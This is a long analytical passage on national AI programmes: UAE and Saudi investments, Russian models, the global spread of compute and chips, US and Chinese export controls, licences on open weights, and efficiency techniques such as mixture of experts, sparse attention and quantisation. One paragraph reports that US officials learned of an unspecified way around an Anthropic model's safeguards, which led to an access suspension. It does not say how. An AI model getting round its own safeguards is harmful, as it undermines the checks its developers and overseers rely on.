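To keep their approval after April, G42 and Core42 must become American companies or apply again. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that G42, the UAE's national champion, has already held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American firms, which would secure its chips but end its national ownership.

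G42 must also run the chips in a compliance system that American officials have approved, and it has promised to match what it builds in the UAE with data centres in the United States, according to AI Spectrum India's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. Chinese companies will find it hard to become major customers of G42. Since November, a data centre has needed an American licence for chips that provide "significant" remote computing to firms with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

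Critics think Abu Dhabi obtained these terms partly through its business with the Trump family. MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren says the "UAE royal behind G42 and MGX" secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026).

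The Commerce Department's rule instead cites the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its own export controls. These are substantial reasons, and the business deals do not prove that anyone traded chips for money. But the UAE did get unusual treatment, since it is the only country in its new export category that belongs to none of the multilateral export control agreements.

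EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that G42's chief executive presents AI services as a possible export industry. Together with MGX's investments, this suggests that the owner mainly wants income after oil and influence in Washington. Falcon and K2 give the country some independence, but its largest investments make it more dependent on American companies.

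### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has put most of its AI programme into one company, Humain. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched it in May 2025 to build data centres, develop models and sell AI products. Abdel Azim (2026) reports in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* that the oil company took its 49 per cent stake in November 2026 and the fund kept 51 per cent. The deal brings Humain new cash, but from a company that is also mostly owned by the Saudi state.

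Most of Humain's larger figures are still plans.

| Money or capacity | Status |
|---|---|
| $2.6 billion from Aramco | Due in cash during 2026 |
| Up to $667 million in state loans | Agreements signed on 8 November |
| $2.5 billion data-centre fund | Humain was seeking investors in September |
| $10 billion fund for investing in AI companies | Launch planned for late 2026 |
| Up to 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems | Deliveries planned from late 2026 |
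| 1.9 or 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 | Target |

Hancock gives a lower target for 2030 than Abdel Azim does. Humain may have raised its target, or the two figures may measure different things. Either target would be a very large increase, since all the data centres in Saudi Arabia had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts early this year.

The state loans, which Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) also reports, show how far the chips lag behind the plans. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), about $293 million is for chips that need roughly 25 megawatts, and $373 million is for substations and power lines that could serve up to 1 gigawatt. Building the grid first is sensible because power lines last much longer than chips, but a 1-gigawatt connection does not mean that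 Humain has customers or chips for it.

Of the 84 megawatts in the Nvidia deal, 50 are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The whole order is about 27,000 chips, and Humain has not disclosed its value (EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*, 2026). If the chips are shared in proportion to power, about 11,000 will be left for Saudi users and other customers, which is enough to be useful for training a model. Buying from AMD as well does not protect Humain from American export controls, because AMD is also American. Saudi Arabia has not received the UAE's favourable status.

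Humain's main language model, Allam, specialises in Arabic. The Saudi data and AI authority began the project before Humain existed. The authority's 2024 paper describes versions adapted from Meta's Llama 2 and a 7-billion-parameter version trained from scratch. Humain launched a chatbot with a 34-billion-parameter Allam model in August 2025. It has since added office software and its own computers, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). These products are meant for Arabic speakers and Saudi companies and are not an attempt at AGI.

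Humain's state owner wants income and jobs outside the oil industry. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, says its planned venture fund will back only companies that promise to use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom. But the Public Investment Fund is also telling its companies to rely less on state money. Humain hopes to list its shares by 2029, with most of its construction spending still to come, so it needs to persuade investors even though it is state-owned.

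### "Strong" AI in Russia

Russia's 2019 national AI strategy makes something like AGI an aim of basic research. It describes "universal (strong)" AI that could solve varied problems, think and adapt as a person does, but calls this a difficult scientific problem and sets no date for solving it. President Vladimir Putin told students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. More recently he has emphasised sovereignty and the need for Russian language models.

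Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, leads the work on these models. The state's National Wealth Fund owns just over half of the bank. In October, Sberbank compared building a foundation model to a nuclear or space programme and described open models as a tool for influencing the world market, according to the business newspaper Vedomosti (2026).

On 26 November the Russian bank Sber released GigaChat 4, an open-weight model that has 708 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them to process each token. Faisal (2026), in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*, notes that the licence allows almost any use, but that American sanctions on the bank limit who can use the model. A Western company might avoid even a free model if using it brought legal risks.

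Shortly before the release, outside experts told Vedomosti that Sberbank's largest model had cost 4 billion to 6 billion roubles to develop, or $50 million to $75 million at 80 roubles to the dollar. Their estimate suggests that one large model costs far less than the Gulf's data centres.

Yandex, Russia's main search company, is the other leading developer. It is privately owned but depends on the government's goodwill, and its Dutch parent had to sell it to Russian investors in 2024.

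### Russian models and Chinese weights

Some Russian models are new and others build on Chinese ones. Sberbank says it trained GigaChat 3 from scratch, although the design closely followed DeepSeek's V3. It claims a "proprietary architecture" for the successor, GigaChat 4, according to a press release on ITWeb, *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026). Like V3, GigaChat 4 divides its work among 256 specialised parts and one shared part. Using a published design is normal and does not mean that Sberbank copied DeepSeek's weights.

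Yandex has openly used Chinese models. It trained YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in February 2025, starting from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but trained a smaller version from scratch. The private lender T-Bank has also adapted Qwen models. Adapting existing models saves scarce computing power, but leaves the developers partly dependent on Chinese firms continuing to publish good ones.

Russia has good reason to economise on chips, because the United States banned sales of advanced chips to Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Nvidia stopped selling there. In 2021 Yandex had opened three supercomputers with about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips in total. Newer chips still arrive through other countries. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian drug company had exported servers with Nvidia's H100 chips to Russia. But smuggled chips cost more, come without the maker's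 support and are hard to obtain in the numbers a frontier model needs.

The state mainly wants independence, and GigaChat gives it a large model that no foreign government can withdraw. Keeping up with foreign models will be harder. According to the online newspaper Vek (2026), a regional head of Sberbank said in October that GigaChat was about a month behind DeepSeek, down from a year at the start. He has an interest in making that claim, and DeepSeek is not the world leader.

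### Whether money and energy are enough

xAI is the best evidence that a company can buy a place at the frontier. Musk raised billions of dollars, built a huge data centre within months and had a competitive model about two years after founding the company. But xAI could recruit from nearby American laboratories and buy Nvidia chips without an export licence. A Gulf company with the same budget would find it harder to recruit, and even G42 has only temporary permission to buy the chips without a licence.

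Falcon shows that money can attract skilled people but that they can easily leave. The Technology Innovation Institute hired a small international team that built Falcon, one of the best open models of 2023. Several of its researchers left that year to found Adaptive ML, a start-up in Paris. MBZUAI has since opened laboratories in Paris and Silicon Valley, which suggests that going where researchers already are is easier than bringing them all to Abu Dhabi. The university's graduates may reduce this problem as more of them gain experience, though the best can also get jobs abroad.

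Russia has a longer tradition in mathematics and programming than the Gulf states, but has lost many specialists. Its digital minister said about 100,000 IT workers left in 2022. Those who stayed have built large models with much less money than the Gulf funds control, but they cannot easily build a frontier model without more chips.

Gulf states can use their money and energy to buy shares in frontier laboratories or host their data centres, but these resources have not yet been enough to make any Gulf state a frontier developer. Hosting has some value to the UAE in a crisis, because the machines are on its soil. But the UAE would need American companies to operate Stargate and American permission to replace the chips when they wear out.

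## How unequal the money and chips are, and who can withhold them

Many other countries also depend on American permission, as the UAE does. Nearly every programme outside China runs on chips that American companies design, and spends much less in a year than one large American technology firm. The exact size of the spending gap is hard to establish.

### How the figures mislead

According to figures from Brookings, Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years. That is about $18 billion a year, less than a quarter of the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025.

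Figures for private investment can also mislead, because they leave out state funds and what companies such as Google and Alibaba spend on data centres from their own revenue. By this measure, investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to *US vs China*, a website that draws on Stanford's AI Index.

Some rankings count planned computing capacity as if it already existed. Voronoi (2025) credits the UAE with the computing power of more than 23 million Nvidia H100s, from about 188,000 chips. Each chip would have to match more than 120 H100s, which no existing chip can do. The figure also exceeds the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Voronoi probably included capacity that the UAE had only announced.

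Counts of chips or data centres don't measure computing power. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models, according to the Taiwanese news site yam News, summarising research by Epoch AI. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but a small hall of ordinary servers counts the same as the Stargate campus in Abilene.

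Customers can rent many AI supercomputers remotely, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, so a machine's location does not show who uses it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier laboratories. A country's total is therefore a poor guide to how much its best laboratory can use for one model.

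### Two estimates of China's share

One Chinese estimate gives China 39 per cent of the world's computing power and the United States 31 per cent. But Epoch AI, using customs records, estimates that 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

The two estimates probably measure different things. Hanso (2025), writing for the Estonian think tank ICDS, describes what Chinese official totals include. The government wanted national capacity to reach 300 exaflops (300 billion billion operations a second) in 2025. In 2023 the country had 633 large data centres, 14 national supercomputing centres and only 60 centres built for AI. The target also counts operations on 32-bit numbers, while AI models mostly use 16-bit or shorter ones. An H100 does roughly fifteen times as many 16-bit operations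 a second as ordinary 32-bit ones, so a 32-bit total greatly understates its capacity for AI work. If the 39 per cent figure comes from a similar count, it may be a fair measure of all computing but would be a poor measure of the ability to train a large model.

Epoch AI's estimate is better for comparing AI programmes, though it too has weaknesses. An earlier version, for May 2025, gave the United States about three quarters and China 15 per cent. That version used a list of known computing clusters that covered only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated its Chinese figures as lower bounds. China's apparent fall from 15 to 10 per cent may therefore come mostly from the change of method.

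Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power, implying a total of around 2 million. Even at the top of the range, China would have only about 3 million, compared with roughly 12 million in the United States.

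Other recent estimates are similar. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one, and Dan Wang's *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency, puts it at about seven to one.

### The programmes on one scale

The first table compares the three largest economies. A dash means that no figure on the same basis was available.

| Measure | United States | China | Europe |
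|---|---|---|---|
| Company investment in one year | $650 billion | About $70 billion | — |
| Share of world AI computing power | 72% | About 10% | Under 5% |
| AI chips, in H100 equivalents | About 12 million | About 2 million | Under 1 million |
| Share of data-centre electricity, 2024 | 45% | 25% | 15% |
| Share of leading AI researchers, 2022 | 42% | 28% | — |

The American investment figure is what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for 2026, according to Brookings. The Chinese figure is a Goldman Sachs forecast for cloud companies, cited in a DC Journal opinion article. The European share of computing power covers the EU and comes from MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). The American and European chip totals are approximate because they come from applying the shares of computing power to Stanford's world total.

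The electricity shares come from the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) and cover all data centres, not just those for AI. The researcher figures come from the think tank MacroPolo, which looked at where people with papers at a leading AI conference worked. That count is four years old, and China's share may well have grown since.

Researchers and electricity are much more evenly spread than advanced chips. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so a lack of power is unlikely to be its main problem. But the inequalities reinforce each other. Wang notes that many Chinese researchers move to American laboratories partly to get more computing power. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms have only about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

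The second table converts smaller programmes to yearly sums, at rounded exchange rates.

| Programme | Money in one year | Compared with $650 billion | Known chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's frontier project | $3.5 billion (2027) | 0.5% | 10,000 Vera Rubins, planned |
| Humain in Saudi Arabia | $2.6 billion from Aramco (2026) | 0.4% | About 27,000 on order |
| EU AI factories | About $1.7 billion (average, 2021–2027) | 0.3% | 24,000 H100 equivalents in JUPITER |
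| Japan's planned model company | About $1.2 billion (five-year average) | 0.2% | 6,128 H200s in a public supercomputer |
| Britain's October 2026 package | About $0.9 billion | 0.1% | 5,448 in Isambard-AI |
| Canada's sovereign computing programme | About $0.3 billion (five-year average) | 0.05% | — |
| IndiaAI Mission | About $0.25 billion (five-year average) | 0.04% | About 38,000, owned by private companies |

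Britain's package may cover more than one year, which would make its yearly figure smaller. Russia and the UAE are missing because their known figures are for single models or investment funds and do not convert into yearly spending.

### What South Korea's money buys

South Korea's 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, is 0.54 per cent of the $650 billion that the four American firms announced for 2026. The Korean sum is public money for one project, and matching private money should at least double it, to about 1 per cent of the American sum. The American sum is everything the four companies plan to invest, including chips that run search engines, place advertisements and serve cloud customers. South Korea's disadvantage in training a single model may therefore be smaller than the ratio suggests, though still very large.

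The project's chip budget of 3.9 trillion won comes to about $290,000 per Vera Rubin chip, while AI chips normally cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

Some of the difference pays for equipment, because Nvidia sells these chips mainly in racks of 72, with ordinary processors, fast connections and liquid cooling. Analysts estimate that a comparable rack from the previous generation costs $3 million to $4 million, or about $40,000 to $55,000 per chip. Even if a Vera Rubin rack cost twice as much, about $180,000 of each $290,000 would be left for storage, buildings, power supply, electricity and staff.

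The price looks reasonable for a complete data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capital cost of a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100 equivalents, or $79,000 each. By Nvidia's specifications, a Vera Rubin chip does at least four times the work of an H100, so South Korea's $290,000 per chip comes to about $72,000 or less per H100 equivalent. The budget might also cover several years of rent. In the third round of its contest, the science ministry is paying about $30,000 to rent each B200, an older chip, for roughly six months, and at that rate $290,000 would pay for nearly five years. Nam reported in October that the ministry had not settled the project's structure, which could include a special purpose company, so the money could be for either building or renting.

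On the same assumption, the 10,000 chips would equal at least 40,000 H100s, about half the capacity of the Horinger site. That is enough for a serious training run, but Horinger has just 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. New AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so chips that arrived nine months late would make up half as large a share of the new supply.

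### American control over chips

A larger budget would not help a country that cannot buy the chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, mostly to American designs. The United States can restrict sales from Taiwan because its export rules apply to many foreign-made goods that rely on American technology. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Other rules cover chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

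Friendly countries are also exposed to US export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have let about eighteen close allies buy AI chips freely and capped sales to most other countries, including India, Switzerland and Poland. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. US decisions alone could have capped India's purchases or lifted the cap, whatever India did.

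### The two governments' decisions on the H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. A seller must also show that the exports will not reduce supply for American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. Supporters of such sales think selling "good enough" chips earns money for American companies and keeps Chinese developers on American technology, while the best chips stay out of reach.

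Opponents of selling the H200 to China think the chip is too powerful. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that, with this generation of chips, Chinese laboratories could match American training clusters for about 50 per cent more money. The main strategic argument for the sales is that they would slow China's own chip industry, but IFP doubts they would slow it by much.

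Brookings reports that Beijing then limited imports to protect its domestic chipmakers. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in late November for permission to enter mainland China. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same raw computing power, so China's government was holding back almost as much computing power as smugglers had probably brought in by the end of 2025.

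Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and perhaps 1 per cent as much in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory by 2028 and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which together give it an advantage of about 100 to 1. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

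Beijing's choice makes more sense as insurance against a new American ban. American officials approved sales of the H200 to China but could ban them again, and Chinese chipmakers need customers now to improve. But the choice leaves Chinese laboratories with slower or smaller training runs.

### How chips get through

Smuggled chips often pass through other countries. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such records can differ for innocent reasons, but a gap of more than $3 billion is hard to explain that way. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, compared with the 170 megawatts drawn by the Horinger site.

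Published model weights also provide evidence. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined them for traces of the random numbers with which training begins. Different chip generations can leave different patterns in these numbers. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell, a generation that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. Earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper chips. The researchers confirmed the Blackwell match for two of the models on real Blackwell chips.

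The pattern shows which kind of chip created the starting weights, but not where the chip was or whether it did the rest of the training. A Chinese firm could have rented the chip abroad. Renting was generally legal when Epoch AI published its smuggling estimates in April, but a rule issued in November now requires licences for many such rentals. Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation.

The controls have therefore made advanced chips scarcer and more expensive in China, but have not kept its best laboratories from using them.

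### What China can withhold

China has some control over the materials. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy come from China, and that China has about 90 per cent of the rare earths needed to make chips. In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals.

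China can do serious damage by withholding a few materials, but a complete break with the United States would still probably hurt China more, because it depends more on others for chips. Epoch AI modelled a disruption around Taiwan and a separation of the two economies, and found that China was 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

Beijing also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry expects most AI technology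 to stay freely exportable. ChinaTalk reported that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

The draft leaves foreigners free to use a Chinese model on the supplier's machines but may restrict them from running it on their own machines, which is what a government that wants independence would prefer. Nobody can recall weights that are already public, so the Emirati K2 Think and Yandex's Qwen-based model would keep working. But if officials in Beijing refused a licence, their developers might have to wait for the next Chinese release or do without it.

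### Eighteen days without Anthropic's newest models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The order applied inside and outside the United States, even to the company's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

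The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company replied that the method had found only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot easily judge the risk.

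Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). On 30 June the department told the company that it no longer needed a licence to export either model (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and access returned the next day. Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

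For foreign governments, this was a very different risk from chip controls. A country that loses access to new chips can keep using its old ones for years, but access to a hosted model can end within hours. The order made no exception for allies. British customers lost access even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards. Kim and Han report that South Korean officials saw the episode as a case for sovereign AI.

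The interruption was short and hurt American customers as much as foreign ones, which gives the US government less reason to repeat it. But if laboratories learn to verify customers' nationality, a later order could cut off only foreigners and would harm the United States much less.

### Conditions on open weights

A company that publishes its weights can still limit their use through the licence. Two common licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, allow almost any use, including in commercial products. Under the terms of Apache 2.0, the copyright permission is perpetual and irrevocable. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and Alibaba has used Apache 2.0 for many Qwen models.

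Meta's licences for its Llama models are stricter. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs separate permission. For the Llama 4 models and the image-reading models in Llama 3.2, Meta gave no rights to companies based in the EU, although Europeans may use products that others build with them. A European ministry could easily download the files, but a local contractor could not lawfully build a service on them. Other developers, such as Cohere with Command A, allow research but charge for commercial use.

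A licence cannot physically prevent anyone from using a model, and a government might ignore one in an emergency. Companies are less likely to ignore a licence, because a court could make them pay damages or withdraw a product. A programme that expects private firms to build on a foreign model should therefore check the licence before spending money on adapting the model.

### Which dependence each kind of sovereign AI removes

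*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers with 137 elements. It records nine positions held by Swiss companies but only one based on production in Switzerland. For Vietnam, it records one position held by Vietnamese companies and four based on factories and other operations in the country. Hosting a company's headquarters or a factory does not by itself give a government control. Nor does having a data centre or a national model, so it is useful to ask what each arrangement could still do if a supplier withdrew.

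| Arrangement | What it protects against | What it still needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign model in a domestic data centre | Data leaving the country | The supplier's continued permission, and chips |
| Foreign open weights on domestic machines | Loss of the current model | The next model, and chips |
| Domestic model on foreign chips | Loss of foreign models | Replacement chips |
| Domestic model on domestic chips | A ban on chip sales | Some machines, memory and materials |

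A country that rents a foreign model over the internet has none of these protections. Shares in a foreign laboratory, such as MGX's stake in Anthropic, bring income and perhaps some influence, but the order of 12 June made no exception for shareholders either.

Combining suppliers can help a business or add a second weakness. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how American chips in cloud data centres now run many Chinese open-weight models. A business using such a service depends on an American cloud company for the machines and on a Chinese developer for improvements. If it keeps a copy of the weights, it can move to another cloud, which a customer of a closed model cannot do.

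Most national programmes aim to build a domestic model on foreign chips. South Korea, Switzerland and India would keep their models and trained staff if an American laboratory cut them off, but they could not expand without Nvidia or a similar supplier. South Korea has an advantage over the others because its companies make much of the high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia needs. Only China is trying to build the whole supply chain at home on a large scale, and it has not yet replaced foreign memory or the most advanced foreign chipmaking machines.

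## How cheaper and smaller models are made

A developer that cannot buy enough chips can try to get more out of the ones it has. It can design a model that needs fewer calculations, store the model's numbers in less space, or build on work that someone else has already paid for. Each method saves a different resource, and most reduce quality somewhat.

### The arithmetic of training

During training, a model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) after another, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make each prediction better. To make a prediction, it does about one multiplication and one addition for every parameter in use. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more operations. Researchers therefore estimate the total with a simple rule:

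training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for any one token. An ordinary, or "dense", model uses all of its parameters for every token. Training a dense model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations. After training, the model only makes predictions, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token it reads or writes. These estimates leave out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which matters in long texts.

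A developer can lower the total by using fewer active parameters or fewer tokens. It can also make each operation cheaper.

Developers can train a model on fewer tokens if the text is better. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the 688-billion-parameter model that the company trained from scratch during South Korea's contest. The model was trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens, fewer than its predecessor, but scored over 30 percentage points higher on some benchmarks. SK Telecom attributes the gains to a smaller, cleaner data mixture that has much more programming and agent data. The company also changed the model's design, so the data may not explain all of the improvement.

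### Mixture of experts

Most large open-weight models now use a mixture-of-experts design to reduce their active parameters. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores how well each one suits the current token. Only the few highest-scoring experts process the token, and the model combines their outputs. DeepSeek also includes shared experts that process every token.

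DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token (DeepSeek, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). A dense model of the same size would need about 18 times as many operations to train on the same text.

The router may send most tokens to a few experts. The others then learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers used to correct this with a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mostly uses a gentler method. After each training step, it slightly lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones. It uses these adjusted scores only to choose experts, not to weight their outputs.

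The loss of quality can be small. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) describes a model from the Emirati university MBZUAI with 36 billion parameters, of which 4 billion are active. It nearly matched a dense 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same data while using about one-seventh as many active parameters. It also had two new attention features, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the expert design.

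A mixture of experts does not save memory, because the chips have to hold every expert in case the router chooses it next. An office with a single server may therefore be better off with a small dense model.

Reducing a model's total parameters as well as its active ones saves memory, but the model loses knowledge. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares two models. Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and Flash has 284 billion, 13 billion of them active. Flash did worse on factual knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks. It came close to Pro on reasoning, but only when DeepSeek let it reason for longer, which uses up part of the saving.

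### Compressed and sparse attention

Attention is the part of a model that compares each token with earlier ones to find those that matter for predicting the next. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this work, because there are twice as many tokens and each is compared with twice as many earlier ones on average. The chips must also store numbers for every earlier token in the KV cache, which can fill their memory in a long conversation.

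Compressed attention reduces the memory needed to store data about earlier tokens. DeepSeek-V3 stores a smaller set of numbers for each token and reconstructs the full set from it when needed.

Sparse attention reads less of the store. A small part of the model that needs little compute first scores the earlier positions, and the main part then reads only those with the highest scores. SK Telecom's A.X K2 reads 2,048 positions for each new token, less than 1 per cent of a 256,000-token text. SK Telecom found no loss of quality on long texts. The model scored 94.6 on RULER, which tests how well a model finds and uses information in long texts. But a sparse model can still miss a detail, such as an exception in one clause of a long contract, if the scoring step ranks it too low.

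DeepSeek-V4 combines the two methods. Some layers compress the KV cache moderately and read selected parts of it, while others compress it heavily and read all of it. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the operations per token and 10 per cent of the KV cache that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, would need. The saving is much smaller for a short question, because attention is then a small part of the computation.

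Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, uses a hybrid design that includes "linear" attention, which needs computation only in proportion to the length of the text. According to Science and Technology Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, Moonshot reports that this and other design changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, K2.

### Low-precision numbers and faster output

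Computers usually store each parameter in 16 bits. An 8-bit number takes half the space and a 4-bit number a quarter, but 4 bits can represent only 16 different values. Developers limit the resulting errors by giving each small group of parameters its own scale and by keeping the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. DeepSeek-V3's parameters would fill about 1,340 gigabytes at 16 bits, 671 at 8 bits and 336 at 4 bits.

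V3 was an early example of a very large model that was also trained mostly with 8-bit numbers, which saves time and memory. V4 goes further and stores most of its experts in 4 bits. This saves memory, but on existing chips its mixed 4-bit and 8-bit calculations run no faster than 8-bit ones. DeepSeek thinks future chips could do the mixed calculations about a third more efficiently.

How much accuracy a model loses when stored in 4-bit form depends on how its developer prepares it. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 to avoid extreme values, which are hard to store in few bits, and the 4-bit version's accuracy stayed within one point of the 8-bit version's. Chan notes that other research has found a clear loss at very low precision. Brookings points out that such compression could let some models run on personal devices.

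Developers can also speed up a finished model. A small add-on predicts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks the predictions all at once and discards any wrong ones. Xing reports that MBZUAI's version makes text generation up to 2.2 times as fast without changing the output.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The model has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took an estimated 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The company trained it on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market.

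| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final training on instructions and reasoning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

These numbers are consistent with each other. Dividing the operations by the time for the main stage gives about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip, roughly a third of an H800's top speed with 16-bit numbers. That is a normal rate for a large training run, so the result can be explained without assuming that DeepSeek hid extra chips.

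The $5.58 million covers much less than many commentators assumed in January 2025, when they compared it with the entire budgets of American laboratories. It excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek itself pointed out, all earlier research and experiments on design and data. The $2 an hour is an assumed rental price. Buying 2,048 chips at, say, $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million, not including servers and a building. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from one of DeepSeek's R1 models, and the $5.58 million does not include the cost of training that model.

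The figure is therefore the cost of repeating the final training run for a team that already knows exactly how to do it. It is still useful to a government because DeepSeek published much of that knowledge.

### What is known about 2026 models

Few costs have been published for newer models, and they cover different things. In the table, the two V4 costs are calculations that assume V3's speed and rent, and the last two are outside estimates.

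| Model | Operations by the rule | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | About $4 million | Main training only |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | About $16 million | Main training only |
| Motif 3 | — | About $15 million | Computing, including experiments |
| Sberbank's largest model before GigaChat 4 | — | $50 million to $75 million | Development |

Sberbank did not necessarily waste money, since its figure may include staff and data that the others leave out.

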